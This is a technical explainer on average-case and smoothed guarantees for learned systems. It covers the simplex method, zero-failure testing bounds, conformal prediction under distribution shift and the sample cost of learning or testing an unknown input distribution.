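# Average-case and smoothed guarantees for learned systems when the input distribution is unknown

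## Worst-case, average-case and smoothed analysis

A learned system is a program whose behaviour is fitted to data, such as a classifier, a language model, or a learned part of an ordinary algorithm. A guarantee is a mathematical bound on a quantity that should be small, like the system's running time or error rate. The strongest kind is a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every allowed input. Often no useful worst-case guarantee exists, or proving one takes an impractical amount of computation.

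Average-case and smoothed guarantees are weaker than worst-case guarantees. An average-case guarantee bounds the expected cost, or the probability of failure, under a stated input distribution, which is the probability law behind the inputs the system receives in use. A smoothed guarantee lies between the worst case and the average case. An adversary, an imagined opponent who wants the system to do badly, picks the input, and then randomness outside the adversary's control perturbs it. Both kinds depend on a probability distribution, and in most applications nobody knows it.

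### Three measures of cost

The definitions come from the analysis of ordinary algorithms. In them, C(x) measures the resources a program uses on input x, for instance the number of steps, where x ranges over all inputs of one size.

- Worst-case cost: the maximum of C(x) over all inputs x.
- Average-case cost under a distribution D: the expectation of C(x) when x comes from D.
- Smoothed cost at noise level τ: the maximum over all inputs x of the expectation of C(x + τg), where g is a vector of independent Gaussian (bell-curve) numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

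Spielman and Teng (2001) introduced the smoothed measure in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. They scale the noise to the magnitude of the input, so τ = 0.01 means noise of about one per cent. The smoothed measure approaches the worst-case measure as τ goes to zero. As τ grows, it approaches an average-case measure for purely random inputs, because the noise outweighs the adversary's choice.

Suppose a program takes a number between 0 and 1 and needs one step on almost every input, but a million steps inside an interval around 0.5 that is one billionth wide. Its worst-case running time is a million steps. Its average is 1.001 steps under the uniform distribution, but the same program averages about 500,000 steps under a distribution that puts half its weight in the bad interval. In smoothed analysis, the adversary maximizes the expected running time by picking 0.5. With τ = 0.001, the noisy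 input still falls in the bad interval with probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the expected running time is 1.4 steps. With τ = 10⁻⁶, it is about 400 steps. With τ = 10⁻¹⁰, the noise is too small to move the input out of the interval, and the expected running time is practically the full million steps.

A good average-case result does not imply a good smoothed one. Spielman and Teng point out that, in high dimension, small noise keeps the input in a region that has exponentially small probability in an average-case analysis. A program could be slow throughout that region with little effect on its average running time.

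Spielman and Teng call an algorithm's smoothed running time polynomial if it is at most a polynomial in the input size and 1/τ, where τ is the size of the random perturbation. They rejected the much stronger requirement of a polynomial in log(1/τ) because they considered it too close to a worst-case bound. For linear programming, any algorithm that met this requirement could be turned into one that is fast on every input.

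### The simplex method

Their test case was linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity, such as profit, subject to n linear inequalities in d variables. The points that satisfy all the inequalities form a many-sided solid. If the solid has corners and a maximum exists, at least one corner attains it. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the quantity as it goes. Each move is called a pivot step, and a pivot rule determines which neighbour comes next. On practical problems, the number of pivot steps grows roughly in proportion to the problem's dimensions.

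In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of linear programs on which the simplex method can visit every corner of the feasible region. The region is a slightly squashed cube. The variable x₁ runs from 0 to 1, each later variable xⱼ runs from εxⱼ₋₁ to 1 − εxⱼ₋₁, and the goal is to maximise the last variable. Take ε = 1/4. With two variables, the corners lie at heights 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, and a walk that always climbs can visit all four. With three variables, the walk visits the four corners of the bottom face at heights 0, 1/16, 3/16 and 1/4, then the four corners of the top face at heights 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. Each new variable doubles the number of corners on the walk, so d variables give 2ᵈ corners, even though a single edge joins the start to the finish. Dantzig's pivot rule visits every corner on a suitably scaled version. With 50 variables, that would take about 36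 years at a million pivot steps a second.

In the late 1970s, by contrast, Karl Heinz Borgwardt used average-case analysis to prove that one version of the simplex method needs only polynomially many steps on average when the constraints come from a distribution that looks the same in every direction. But a linear program that schedules trains does not resemble a table of random numbers. Spielman and Teng quote the mathematician Alan Edelman, who called it a mistake to link a random matrix with the intuitive idea of a typical one.

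Spielman and Teng let an adversary choose the linear program, then added independent Gaussian noise to every coefficient in the constraints. They analysed the simplex method under the shadow vertex rule, which follows the outline of the feasible region's projection onto a plane. The number of corners on that outline bounds the number of steps. The noise makes nearly flat corners unlikely, and each sharper corner uses up more of the outline's 360-degree turn, which limits the number of corners. The expected running time is therefore polynomial in the number of constraints n, the number of variables d and 1/τ, where τ is the standard deviation of the noise.

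*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) gives Spielman and Teng's polynomial bound as τ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, leaving out logarithmic factors. For 10 variables, 100 constraints and τ = 0.01, the bound is 10²⁸⁷, while such a program has at most about 1.7 × 10¹³ corners to visit. Spielman and Teng themselves called the proofs very loose. The bound was far too large to be a useful estimate, but it showed that the exponential examples are fragile under this kind of noise.

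Two decades of work have lowered the smoothed bound. Bach and Huiberts prove the sharpest one now known, which is of order τ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4) pivot steps. On the same example, this expression comes to about 80,000, ignoring an unstated constant and a smaller term that does not depend on τ. The previous best bound had τ^(−3/2) in place of τ^(−1/2). Bach and Huiberts improved on it by randomly choosing one of the two directions that span the projection plane, so that part of the useful randomness comes from the algorithm rather than the data.

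Bach and Huiberts also prove that no pivot rule can have a better exponent on τ, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof uses instances with about (4/τ)ᵈ constraints, which is 10²⁶ for 10 variables and τ = 0.01. It therefore settles how the bound must depend on τ when n may be that large, but not for programs of ordinary size.

### The dispute over the noise

Bach, Black, Huiberts and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that real linear programs do not carry the noise that smoothed analysis assumes. This criticism comes from inside the field, since Huiberts also works on smoothed analysis.

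The plainest objection from Bach and colleagues is that Gaussian noise on every coefficient turns all the zeros into small non-zero numbers. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are non-zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables, so the noise produces programs that practitioners never see. Spielman and Teng had noticed this and suggested perturbing only the non-zero entries. Bach and colleagues show that this repair fails for at least one standard pivot rule, Bland's rule. The Klee–Minty construction works for any ε between 0 and 1/2, and the different occurrences of ε need not be equal. Starting at ε = 1/4, one can add small but constant-size noise to every non-zero entry, and the simplex method with Bland's rule still takes exponentially many steps.

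Another difficulty is that the smoothed bound improves as the noise grows, which would suggest that solvers run faster on less precise data. But solver manuals recommend that users supply coefficients at the highest precision they have, because rounding can damage performance.

The coefficients are also not independent of one another. Bach and colleagues give an example from the literature on robust optimisation, a standard test problem called PILOT4. One of its constraints has coefficients such as −15.79081 and −8.598819, which look like noisy measurements. Yet changing each of these coefficients independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate the constraint by 150% on average. The digits are evidently related in some way that independent noise destroys.

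The proposed alternative, "by-the-book analysis", models the software as well as the data. Its assumptions are based on the source code of the open-source solvers HiGHS and Glop, the manuals of the commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviews with developers. Solvers accept answers that violate a constraint by a small tolerance, typically 10⁻⁶, and many deliberately add random perturbations of about that size to the bounds or the objective. The analysis uses this randomness and does not perturb the constraint matrix, so entries that are zero stay zero.

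The resulting bound on the expected number of pivot steps is of order d^(3/2) · ln n · √(M/tolerance), times the square root of a further logarithm. Here M is the mean width of the solid of allowed points, averaged over all directions. The Klee–Minty solid fits inside a unit cube, so its M is at most about 5.6 for 50 variables. The factors d^(3/2) and √(M/tolerance) then multiply to roughly 840,000, compared with 10¹⁵ corners. The full bound also includes the logarithms and a large constant, but it does not grow exponentially with the number of variables, and it does not assume that the data are noisy.

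M can also be measured. On the benchmark collection MIPLIB 2017, most of the problems that Bach and colleagues could measure had a mean width below that of a unit cube. The widths were larger on the older NETLIB collection. They dropped every problem that came back as unbounded or infeasible, which left 186 of 240 problems in MIPLIB and only 58 of 114 in NETLIB. The evidence that M is small in practice is therefore preliminary, as they acknowledge.

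The new model also departs from practice. It assumes the shadow vertex rule, which solvers seldom use, as well as exact arithmetic and a particular noise distribution, whereas existing solvers draw noise from a uniform one. Glop doesn't perturb the objective by default. Taken literally, the bound also implies that changing the tolerance by a factor of 100 could change the running time by a factor of 10, and Bach and colleagues know of no report of such an effect. Bach and colleagues clearly have the better argument on sparse data, but neither theory yet explains the near-linear growth that users see.

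The dispute matters beyond linear programming because it depends on the source of the randomness. A model of naturally occurring noise is an empirical claim that can be false. But when a program adds the noise itself, as some classifiers do to their inputs, its designer knows the noise distribution exactly.

### Two forms of smoothing

The original form of smoothing adds noise of level τ to an input. This suits data made of real numbers, such as coefficients or pixel values, but makes little sense for a sentence or a medical code, where there is no small step from one value to the next.

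The other form limits how much probability the adversary can place on any set of inputs. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021), the adversary chooses the distribution from which the input is drawn. The limit depends on a base measure μ, which is a reference distribution over the possible inputs, and a smoothness σ between 0 and 1. The adversary's distribution D must be σ-smooth, meaning that D(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ for every set A of inputs, so no input is more than 1/σ times as likely under D as under μ. At σ = 1 the adversary must use μ itself, and the analysis is average-case. As σ approaches 0, the limit disappears and the analysis becomes worst-case.

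Suppose there are a million possible inputs, equally likely under μ, and σ = 0.01. The adversary can give each input a probability of at most one in 10,000, so it must spread its choice over at least 10,000 inputs. If a system fails on only one input, the adversary can raise the failure rate from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. If the system fails on 10,000 inputs, which is 1% under μ, the adversary can make it fail every time.

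Gaussian noise also limits concentration, so one can translate between the two forms, but the corresponding σ shrinks exponentially with dimension. In one dimension, noise of level τ = 0.1 has a peak density about 4 times that of the uniform distribution on a unit cube, ignoring noise that falls outside the cube, which corresponds to σ = 0.25. In 10 dimensions σ is about 10⁻⁶, and in 100 dimensions about 10⁻⁶⁰. A bound that grows like 1/σ is then useless, but one that grows like log(1/σ) may still be useful. Some bounds on regret (the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight) grow this slowly.

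The cap applies to sentences and medical codes as readily as to numbers, but someone has to choose a base measure. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* uses the uniform distribution. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) uses the same definition and extends its results to any known base distribution. The uniform distribution is a poor base measure for photographs or written text, since almost every uniformly random image is static, but no better one is available.

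### What a guarantee can bound

The simplex results concern running time, but Haghtalab and colleagues note that smoothed analysis makes sense for any numerical measure of performance. Learned systems have at least three candidate measures, and it is easy to mistake a guarantee about one for a guarantee about another.

The cost C may be the time it takes to train the system on its data, the error of the trained system, or the computation needed to verify it. Error is the probability that the system answers a new input wrongly. *Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) applies smoothing to the standard for error by requiring the learner to compete only with classifiers that withstand small random noise. Verification means proving that the trained system behaves properly on a given set of inputs.

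Training may finish quickly on typical data yet return a classifier that is wrong half the time, and a classifier may be right on 99.9% of inputs even when proving where it fails is infeasible. An average also means something different for running time than for accuracy. An operator can stop a slow training run and restart it, so a small chance of a slow run is a nuisance. A wrong answer often looks just like a right one, so it may go unnoticed, and a failure rate of one in a thousand means about a thousand failures in a million uses.

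### Terms from learning theory

Most guarantees about error assume i.i.d. data, meaning examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Independence rules out counting near-copies of the same example as separate evidence. The fixed distribution connects the examples already seen to future inputs. Distribution shift occurs when the distribution in use differs from the one the system was trained or tested on, and an i.i.d. guarantee then no longer applies.

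The simplest way to learn from such data is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The learner has a class of candidate rules and chooses the one with the smallest loss, such as the number of mistakes, on the data seen so far. The danger is that a rich class will contain some rule that fits the sample by luck.

VC dimension measures that richness for rules that answer yes or no. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that answer yes above some threshold on a line have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the lower of two points yes and the upper one no. Halfspaces, which answer yes on one side of a flat boundary, have VC dimension d + 1 in d dimensions. If the number of i.i.d. examples is well above the VC dimension, then with high probability every rule in the class has an error on the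 sample close to its true error, whatever the distribution. ERM then finds a nearly best rule in the class.

In agnostic learning, a learner succeeds if its error is close to that of the best rule in the class, even if that rule fits the labels poorly. If the best halfspace is wrong on 8% of inputs and the permitted excess is one percentage point, the learner's error can be at most 9%. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) explains that this allows for a badly chosen class and even for labels that an adversary has corrupted. A modest number of examples may be enough to identify a nearly best halfspace, but without assumptions about the input distribution, finding a nearly best rule is computationally hard even for simple classes. An error guarantee can therefore hold under every distribution and still be unachievable in practice because training would require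 too much computation.

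## Average-case guarantees from test samples

An average-case guarantee holds under a particular input distribution, and it can be proved using inputs drawn from that distribution, without a formula for it. For example, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot doesn't know the probability of each question, but it can pick 10,000 questions at random from its log and pay people to judge the answers. If the chatbot's failure probability under the distribution behind the log is p, each randomly picked question is like a coin toss that lands on "failure" with that probability. The expected number of failures among the 10,000 therefore depends only on p, however complicated the questions are.

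Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) proves bounds of this kind for every input distribution and every classifier. The only assumption he regards as unverifiable is that the examples are independent draws from the distribution. That assumption would fail badly if the 10,000 questions were 100 questions in 100 paraphrases each and the chatbot treated all paraphrases of a question alike. The company would then have run only 100 independent tests.

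### Tests without a failure

Suppose the system passes all n tests. A system with failure probability p does this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). That number falls below a chosen small δ as soon as p exceeds ln(1/δ)/n. A clean record therefore supports the following bound with confidence 1 − δ:

failure probability ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so 10,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the bound only to about 7 in 10,000, but making the bound ten times smaller at the same confidence takes ten times as many tests without a failure.

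When some tests fail, the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, applies. It is the largest failure probability p at which the chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is at least δ. One failure in 10,000 tests gives a bound of 4.7 in 10,000, and ten failures give 17 in 10,000. Langford recommends this calculation over the common practice of taking two standard deviations on either side of the observed error rate. When no tests fail, that practice gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the system can never fail.

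*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact bound to reinforcement-learning policies, programs that have learned from rewards which action to take. The tester runs the policy for many episodes at a fixed noise setting and counts the failures, and the resulting certificate covers only that setting. By the formula for clean records, certifying a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes without a failure.

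The confidence level describes the testing procedure and is easy to abuse. A system that fails 3 times in 10,000 still has about a 5% chance of passing the test with no failures. If a developer tests 20 such systems and releases any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing δ by the number of candidates corrects for this and raises the bound from 3 to 6 in 10,000. Langford's version also requires the developer to choose a classifier before seeing the test examples.

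Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, relax that last requirement in a study of age checks at shop tills. The software estimates a customer's age and lets anyone above a threshold buy age-restricted goods such as alcohol. They run the test first and then set the threshold at the highest estimate for any minor tested, so no minor in the test exceeds it and the software always passes. They warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make the software look more reliable than it is.

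The bound still holds, however, for a single threshold and i.i.d. tests. If a fraction p of minors would exceed the threshold, the highest of n estimates falls below it only when all n do, which again has probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ.

The simulation assumes that the estimation error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years. It uses samples of 60, 600 and 1,500 minors, enough to support reliabilities of 95%, 99.5% and 99.8% at 95% confidence. The resulting thresholds are 23.4, 26.9 and 25.1 years. The sample of 600 gives the highest threshold because of a single outlier. That threshold would stop 29% of adults for a manual check, a share that the failure bound does not limit.

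The simulated minors are spread evenly over the ages 12 to 17. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues left out younger children because they are easy cases that would make the software look more accurate. But the minors who try to buy alcohol may be mostly 17. With a threshold of 25.1 years, the simulated software passes about 0.09% of minors in the even mix and about 0.35% of 17-year-olds. The failure rate is about four times as high with the same software and threshold because the inputs are different.

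### When inputs in use differ from test inputs

*Science of Safe AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems, but says they are brittle under distribution shift and can miss rare events. How much of a test result still holds after a shift depends on how far the shift can raise the probability of inputs on which the system fails.

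The cap from smoothed analysis measures exactly this, with the test distribution as the base measure μ. If no input is more than 1/σ times as likely in use as in testing, the same limit holds for the whole set of inputs on which the system fails, so

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing / σ

*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) uses the same inequality to show that a bounded ratio multiplies a classifier's error by at most that bound. In the age example, if a shop's under-age customers are all 17, that age is six times as likely there as in the test, so σ is 1/6. The inequality bounds the failure rate at 0.52%, and the actual rate is 0.35%.

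The inequality assumes that an input that passes in testing would also pass in use. If the correct answers change as well, such as when a shop changes its refund policy, the cap must apply to pairs of inputs and correct answers.

With σ = 0.01, the bound of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3%. To guarantee a failure rate of one in a million in use, the rate in testing must be at most one in 100 million. Showing this takes about 300 million tests without a failure, or nine and a half years at one test per second. Even with no shift, the same target takes about 3 million tests, so very rare failures need methods other than plain sampling.

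| σ | Bound in use after 10,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3 million |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 30 million |
| 0.01 | 3% | 300 million |
| 0.001 | 30% | 3 billion |
| 0.0001 | none | 30 billion |

Every row describes the same system with the same clean record. A developer who does not know σ cannot tell which row applies, and so cannot put a number on the guarantee. The inequality is useful only to someone who can justify a particular value of σ, even though some value may well exist.

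A value of σ is hard to defend because it depends on the single input most over-represented in use relative to training. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an example in which all outcomes are equally likely, but use has one more possible outcome than training. With 999 outcomes in training and 1,000 in use, the ratio of the new outcome's probability in use to its probability in training is infinite. σ is therefore zero and the bound guarantees nothing, although only a thousandth of the probability has moved.

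Total variation distance is a less strict measure of shift. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. Here it is 0.001. The failure rate in use is at most the rate in testing plus this distance, so a test bound of 0.03% becomes 0.13%. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but showing a failure rate below one in a million this way would require a distance below one in a million.

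When inputs have many components, a slight shift in each one can make σ tiny. Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve, and every mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation between testing and use. The change in any one measurement would be hard to notice, but together the changes make a typical input in use about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times as likely as it was in testing. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this for comparisons between treated and untreated patients. If the likelihood ratio stays under a fixed cap as the number of measurements grows, the average difference in means must shrink towards zero, unless the measurements are strongly correlated.

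Their results also suggest a partial check on the cap. An operator can collect inputs from use, without the correct answers, and train a second classifier to tell them apart from test inputs. If the cap is 100, meaning that neither distribution makes any input more than 100 times as likely as the other does, then no classifier can be right more than about 99% of the time on an even mix of the two, so a higher accuracy would show that the cap is wrong.

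Low accuracy in a classifier trained to tell test inputs from inputs in use does not confirm the assumption about σ. Suppose one kind of input makes up a millionth of the test inputs and a thousandth of the inputs in use. Then σ is at most 0.001, yet the best classifier is only 50.05% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. If the system fails only on that kind of input, its failure rate is a thousand times higher in use than in testing. A system can also have low average error even though someone has deliberately planted inputs on which it fails, and that person can use them as often as they like.

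### Conformal prediction

The tests so far measure how often a finished system fails. Conformal prediction instead adjusts the system's output until the failure rate matches a target. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the early 2000s. The system returns a set of possible answers and fails if the set omits the correct one. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct answer.

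In the common "split" version, the developer sets aside calibration examples, which have known answers and were not used in training. For example, a model that identifies animals in photographs might have 999 calibration photographs and a target coverage of 90%.

1. Give each calibration photograph a score that measures how badly the model did on it, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct species.
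2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new photograph, return every species whose score is at most 0.85, which here means every species with a probability of at least 15%.

The proof requires only exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 999 calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable. The score of the new photograph's correct species is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, leaving ties aside, so it falls among the lowest 900 with probability 90%. For n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the calibration score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and coverage is at least 1 − α.

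The age threshold was a special case. If it is set at the highest of n estimates, the next minor's estimate exceeds it with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one by returning larger sets, and a set that lists almost every species is correct but useless. Users therefore need to know the typical set size as well as the coverage.

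The 90% is an average in two respects. First, it is an average over calibration samples. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the usual guarantee holds on average over many repeated experiments, but a user has only one calibration sample. With 999 examples, the coverage from a particular sample usually lies between 88% and 92%. With 99 examples, it usually lies between about 84% and 96%.

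The second average is over inputs, and it can hide much larger differences. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a simulation with five possible answers and a 90% coverage target. With 200 calibration examples, three ways of constructing the prediction sets all had overall coverage within half a percentage point of the target. They covered the correct answer 95% to 97% of the time on easy inputs, but only 73% to 79% of the time on hard ones. The overall figures imply that about 28% of the inputs were hard. A user with only hard cases would see more than twice the 10% miss rate that the target allows.

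### Correcting conformal prediction for shift

If the input distribution in use differs from the one in calibration, the new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank. The density-ratio inequality still bounds the miss rate in use by α/σ. For σ = 0.01, guaranteeing 90% coverage in use requires α = 0.001, or 99.9% coverage in calibration, which makes the prediction sets larger.

A more efficient correction is possible under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of correct answers for any given input does not. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by the ratio of its input's probability density in use to its density in calibration, then computes the threshold from the weighted scores. For a shop whose under-age customers are all 17, scores from 17-year-olds would get a weight of 6 and all other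 scores a weight of 0. This discards five-sixths of the calibration data but restores the guarantee.

The new input also has a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinitely bad. Suppose there are 999 calibration examples with an average weight of 1, and the target is 90%. Any new input with a weight above 111 accounts for more than a tenth of the total weight, so the method has to return every possible answer. The guarantee still holds for inputs that were very rare in calibration, but the answer is uninformative.

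Weighting therefore requires the density ratio at every calibration input and at the new one, whereas the inequality requires only its maximum. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* states that users must know this ratio exactly or approximate it well to get correct coverage. They can estimate it from a large collection of unlabelled inputs, but these estimates are least reliable when the two distributions differ greatly. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, prove a limit even on estimating a single number, the average logarithm of a density ratio. Any confidence interval for it that is valid for all distributions has a minimum width, which falls only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

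*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) guarantees coverage for a whole class of shifts at once, including shifts in the correct answers, so the user does not need to estimate one particular ratio. The user must fix the class in advance, and the true ratio must belong to it and stay below a known bound. Ben David, Lu and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that weighting during training can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data.

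### Coverage measured under shift

*KMM-CP* (2026) measures the loss of coverage on real molecules. It applies ordinary, unweighted conformal prediction to standard drug-research datasets and compares a random split between calibration and test data with a split based on chemical fingerprints. The fingerprint split makes the test molecules differ systematically from the calibration molecules. For coverage targets from 50% to 90%, the study reports the average gap between target and measured coverage, in percentage points.

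| Dataset | Random split | Shifted split |
|---|---|---|
| AMES | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| HIV | 0.4 | 18.3 |
| BBB-Martins | 3.5 | 45.8 |

The gap counts too much coverage the same as too little. The targets average 70%, so excess coverage alone could produce an average gap of at most 30 points. The gap on BBB-Martins is larger than that, so at least part of it must come from sets that miss the correct answer too often. The random splits show that the method works as the theorem guarantees when its assumption holds, but a user could not have foreseen the shifted results from the calibration data.

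A result for language models is more favourable but less informative. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrates a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a coverage target of 88%, and then tests it on other sets of questions. Coverage stayed above a theoretical lower bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But the bound subtracts the total variation distance from the target, so at a distance of 0.5 it would be no more than 38%. A system could therefore stay above the bound and still fall far short of its target.

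Users can also protect themselves by planning for the worst group of inputs. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests this on data from 26 domains that appear in different proportions in each test environment. Standard conformal prediction fell short of its target coverage in some environments. A method that calibrates for the worst case reached the target in all of them, but its coverage was far higher than requested, which means its prediction sets were larger than necessary.

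*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares conformal methods with other ways of estimating uncertainty on seven engineering datasets. Each method predicts a number with an interval around it. Without shift, all four conformal methods came close to their target coverage on every dataset, and the lowest coverage was 94.6%. Coverage fell under mild shift and much further under severe shift. At the most severe level, no method that had to return an interval for every input kept its target coverage.

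## What can be learned or assumed about an unknown distribution

Correcting a test result for distribution shift requires some knowledge of the deployment distribution, such as its density ratio to the test distribution or an upper bound on that ratio. An operator may know the deployment distribution exactly, have only samples from it, know that it belongs to some family, or know nothing about it. With less knowledge, guarantees require more samples or become weaker, and with no knowledge, an average-case guarantee becomes a worst-case one.

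### A known distribution

Engineers know the exact input distribution when they generate the randomness themselves, for instance in a simulator, and can then design the program around it. Suppose a program must find a prize in one of 100 boxes by opening them one at a time. If the prize is in the first box 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any other, a program that starts with the first box opens 6 boxes on average.

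Some learning problems remain computationally hard even when the learner knows the input distribution. For example, suppose a cipher uses a secret key to turn each 100-bit string into a single bit, and the learner knows that the strings are uniformly random. An efficient learner that could predict the bit for new strings after seeing examples would break the cipher, so no such learner exists if the cipher is secure.

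In other problems, extra data can replace computation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of rules that each encode the solution to a logic puzzle. An informative example contains the whole puzzle and one digit of its encoded solution. One such example determines the rule, so the VC dimension is 1, but the learner must solve the puzzle to find the rule. If the number of examples is proportional to the number of variables in the puzzle, the learner can instead recover the solution from the digits. With only logarithmically many examples, a fast learner would yield a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A modified construction gives the same kind of trade-off for uniform inputs.

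### Learning or testing a distribution from samples

Suppose there are N possible inputs and an operator wants to estimate their distribution to within total variation distance ε. The obvious method is to count how often each input occurs among n samples. For an input of probability p, the standard error of the estimate is at most √(p/n). The errors sum to at most √(N/n) over all N inputs, and total variation distance is half the sum of the errors. The method therefore needs about N/(4ε²) samples, and no other method can use fewer than order N/ε².

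Testing requires fewer samples than learning. A tester is given a particular distribution and only has to decide whether the true one equals it or differs from it by at least ε. For the uniform distribution, the tester can count pairs of identical samples. Two samples coincide with probability 1/N if the true distribution is uniform, and with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/N if it is at distance ε or more from uniform. There are about n²/2 pairs among n samples, so the uniform distribution produces about n²/(2N) coincidences, with fluctuations of about the square root of that number. The excess coincidences from a distribution at distance ε or more exceed these fluctuations when n is of order √N/ε². The same order of samples is enough to test any other fully specified distribution.

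With ε = 0.1, and leaving out constant factors, the costs are as follows.

| Possible inputs | Samples to learn the distribution | Samples to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 |
| 1 million | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 10³² | 10¹⁷ |

The last row describes strings of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text. Even a much cruder test takes about 2⁵⁰ samples. Suppose a distribution is uniform over a randomly chosen half of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings. It is at distance 1/2 from uniform, yet its samples look exactly like uniform ones until a string repeats, because the tester does not know which half is missing. Among a billion samples, the chance of any repeat is below one in a trillion under either distribution. The difference only begins to show at about 2⁵⁰ samples, where the expected number of repeats is about a half for the uniform distribution and one for the other. Collecting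 that many samples at a million per second would take 36 years.

Nobody can therefore use a general equality test to check that sentences or photographs follow a specified distribution. However, a learner may need only a less demanding test of the few properties its proof uses.

### Known families and smooth densities

Learning a distribution takes far fewer samples if it belongs to a family with few parameters. A Gaussian in 20 dimensions has 20 means and 210 variances and covariances, and learning it to within total variation distance 0.1 takes on the order of 40,000 samples. Measurement noise often fits such a family reasonably well, but photographs and sentences do not.

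A weaker assumption is that the probability density is smooth. The smoothness β is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. On a bounded region in d dimensions, the best achievable error with n samples shrinks like

n^(−β/(2β+d))

This rate comes from a trade-off in how widely to average. One can estimate the density at a point by counting the samples in a small box of side h around it. For β up to 2, averaging over the box introduces an error of about h^β (smoother densities need a weighted average). The box holds about n·h^d samples, so the relative random error is about 1/√(n·h^d). A wider box lowers the random error but increases the averaging error, and the two are equal at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)).

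Suppose the data have 20 dimensions, β = 2, and the target error is 0.1. Leaving out constants, the blur h² must be 0.1, so each box has sides of 0.32 and fills only 10⁻¹⁰ of a unit cube. Bringing the random error down to 0.1 takes 100 samples per box, or 10¹² for the whole cube. Halving the target error multiplies that number by 4,096. In one dimension, an error of 0.1 takes about 300 samples, and halving it takes fewer than six times as many.

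Smoothness is a plausible assumption for a few physical measurements, such as temperature and pressure, but a colour photograph has millions of dimensions, and text has no density in this sense.

### Guarding against every distribution

A designer who knows nothing about the distribution could prepare for the hardest one. Andrew Yao proved in 1977 that this leads back to worst-case analysis. For a finite set of inputs and programs, Yao's principle equates two quantities:

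- the lowest average cost that a deterministic program can achieve against the hardest input distribution;
- the lowest expected cost that a randomised program can guarantee on every input, where the expectation is over the program's own random choices.

In the example of the 100 boxes, any fixed order takes 100 steps if the prize is in the last box opened. A random order takes 50.5 steps on average, wherever the prize is. If the prize is equally likely to be in each box, every fixed order also takes 50.5 steps on average, so the two quantities match. The designer who knew about the first box needed only 6 steps on average.

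One half of the principle is easy to prove. A randomised program chooses among deterministic programs at random, so its average cost on any input distribution is at least that of the best deterministic program. Its expected cost on its worst input is at least its average cost. The best deterministic program's average cost on the hardest distribution is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case expected cost of any randomised program. The other half, that some distribution makes this bound tight, follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games, with the designer choosing a program and an opponent choosing an input.

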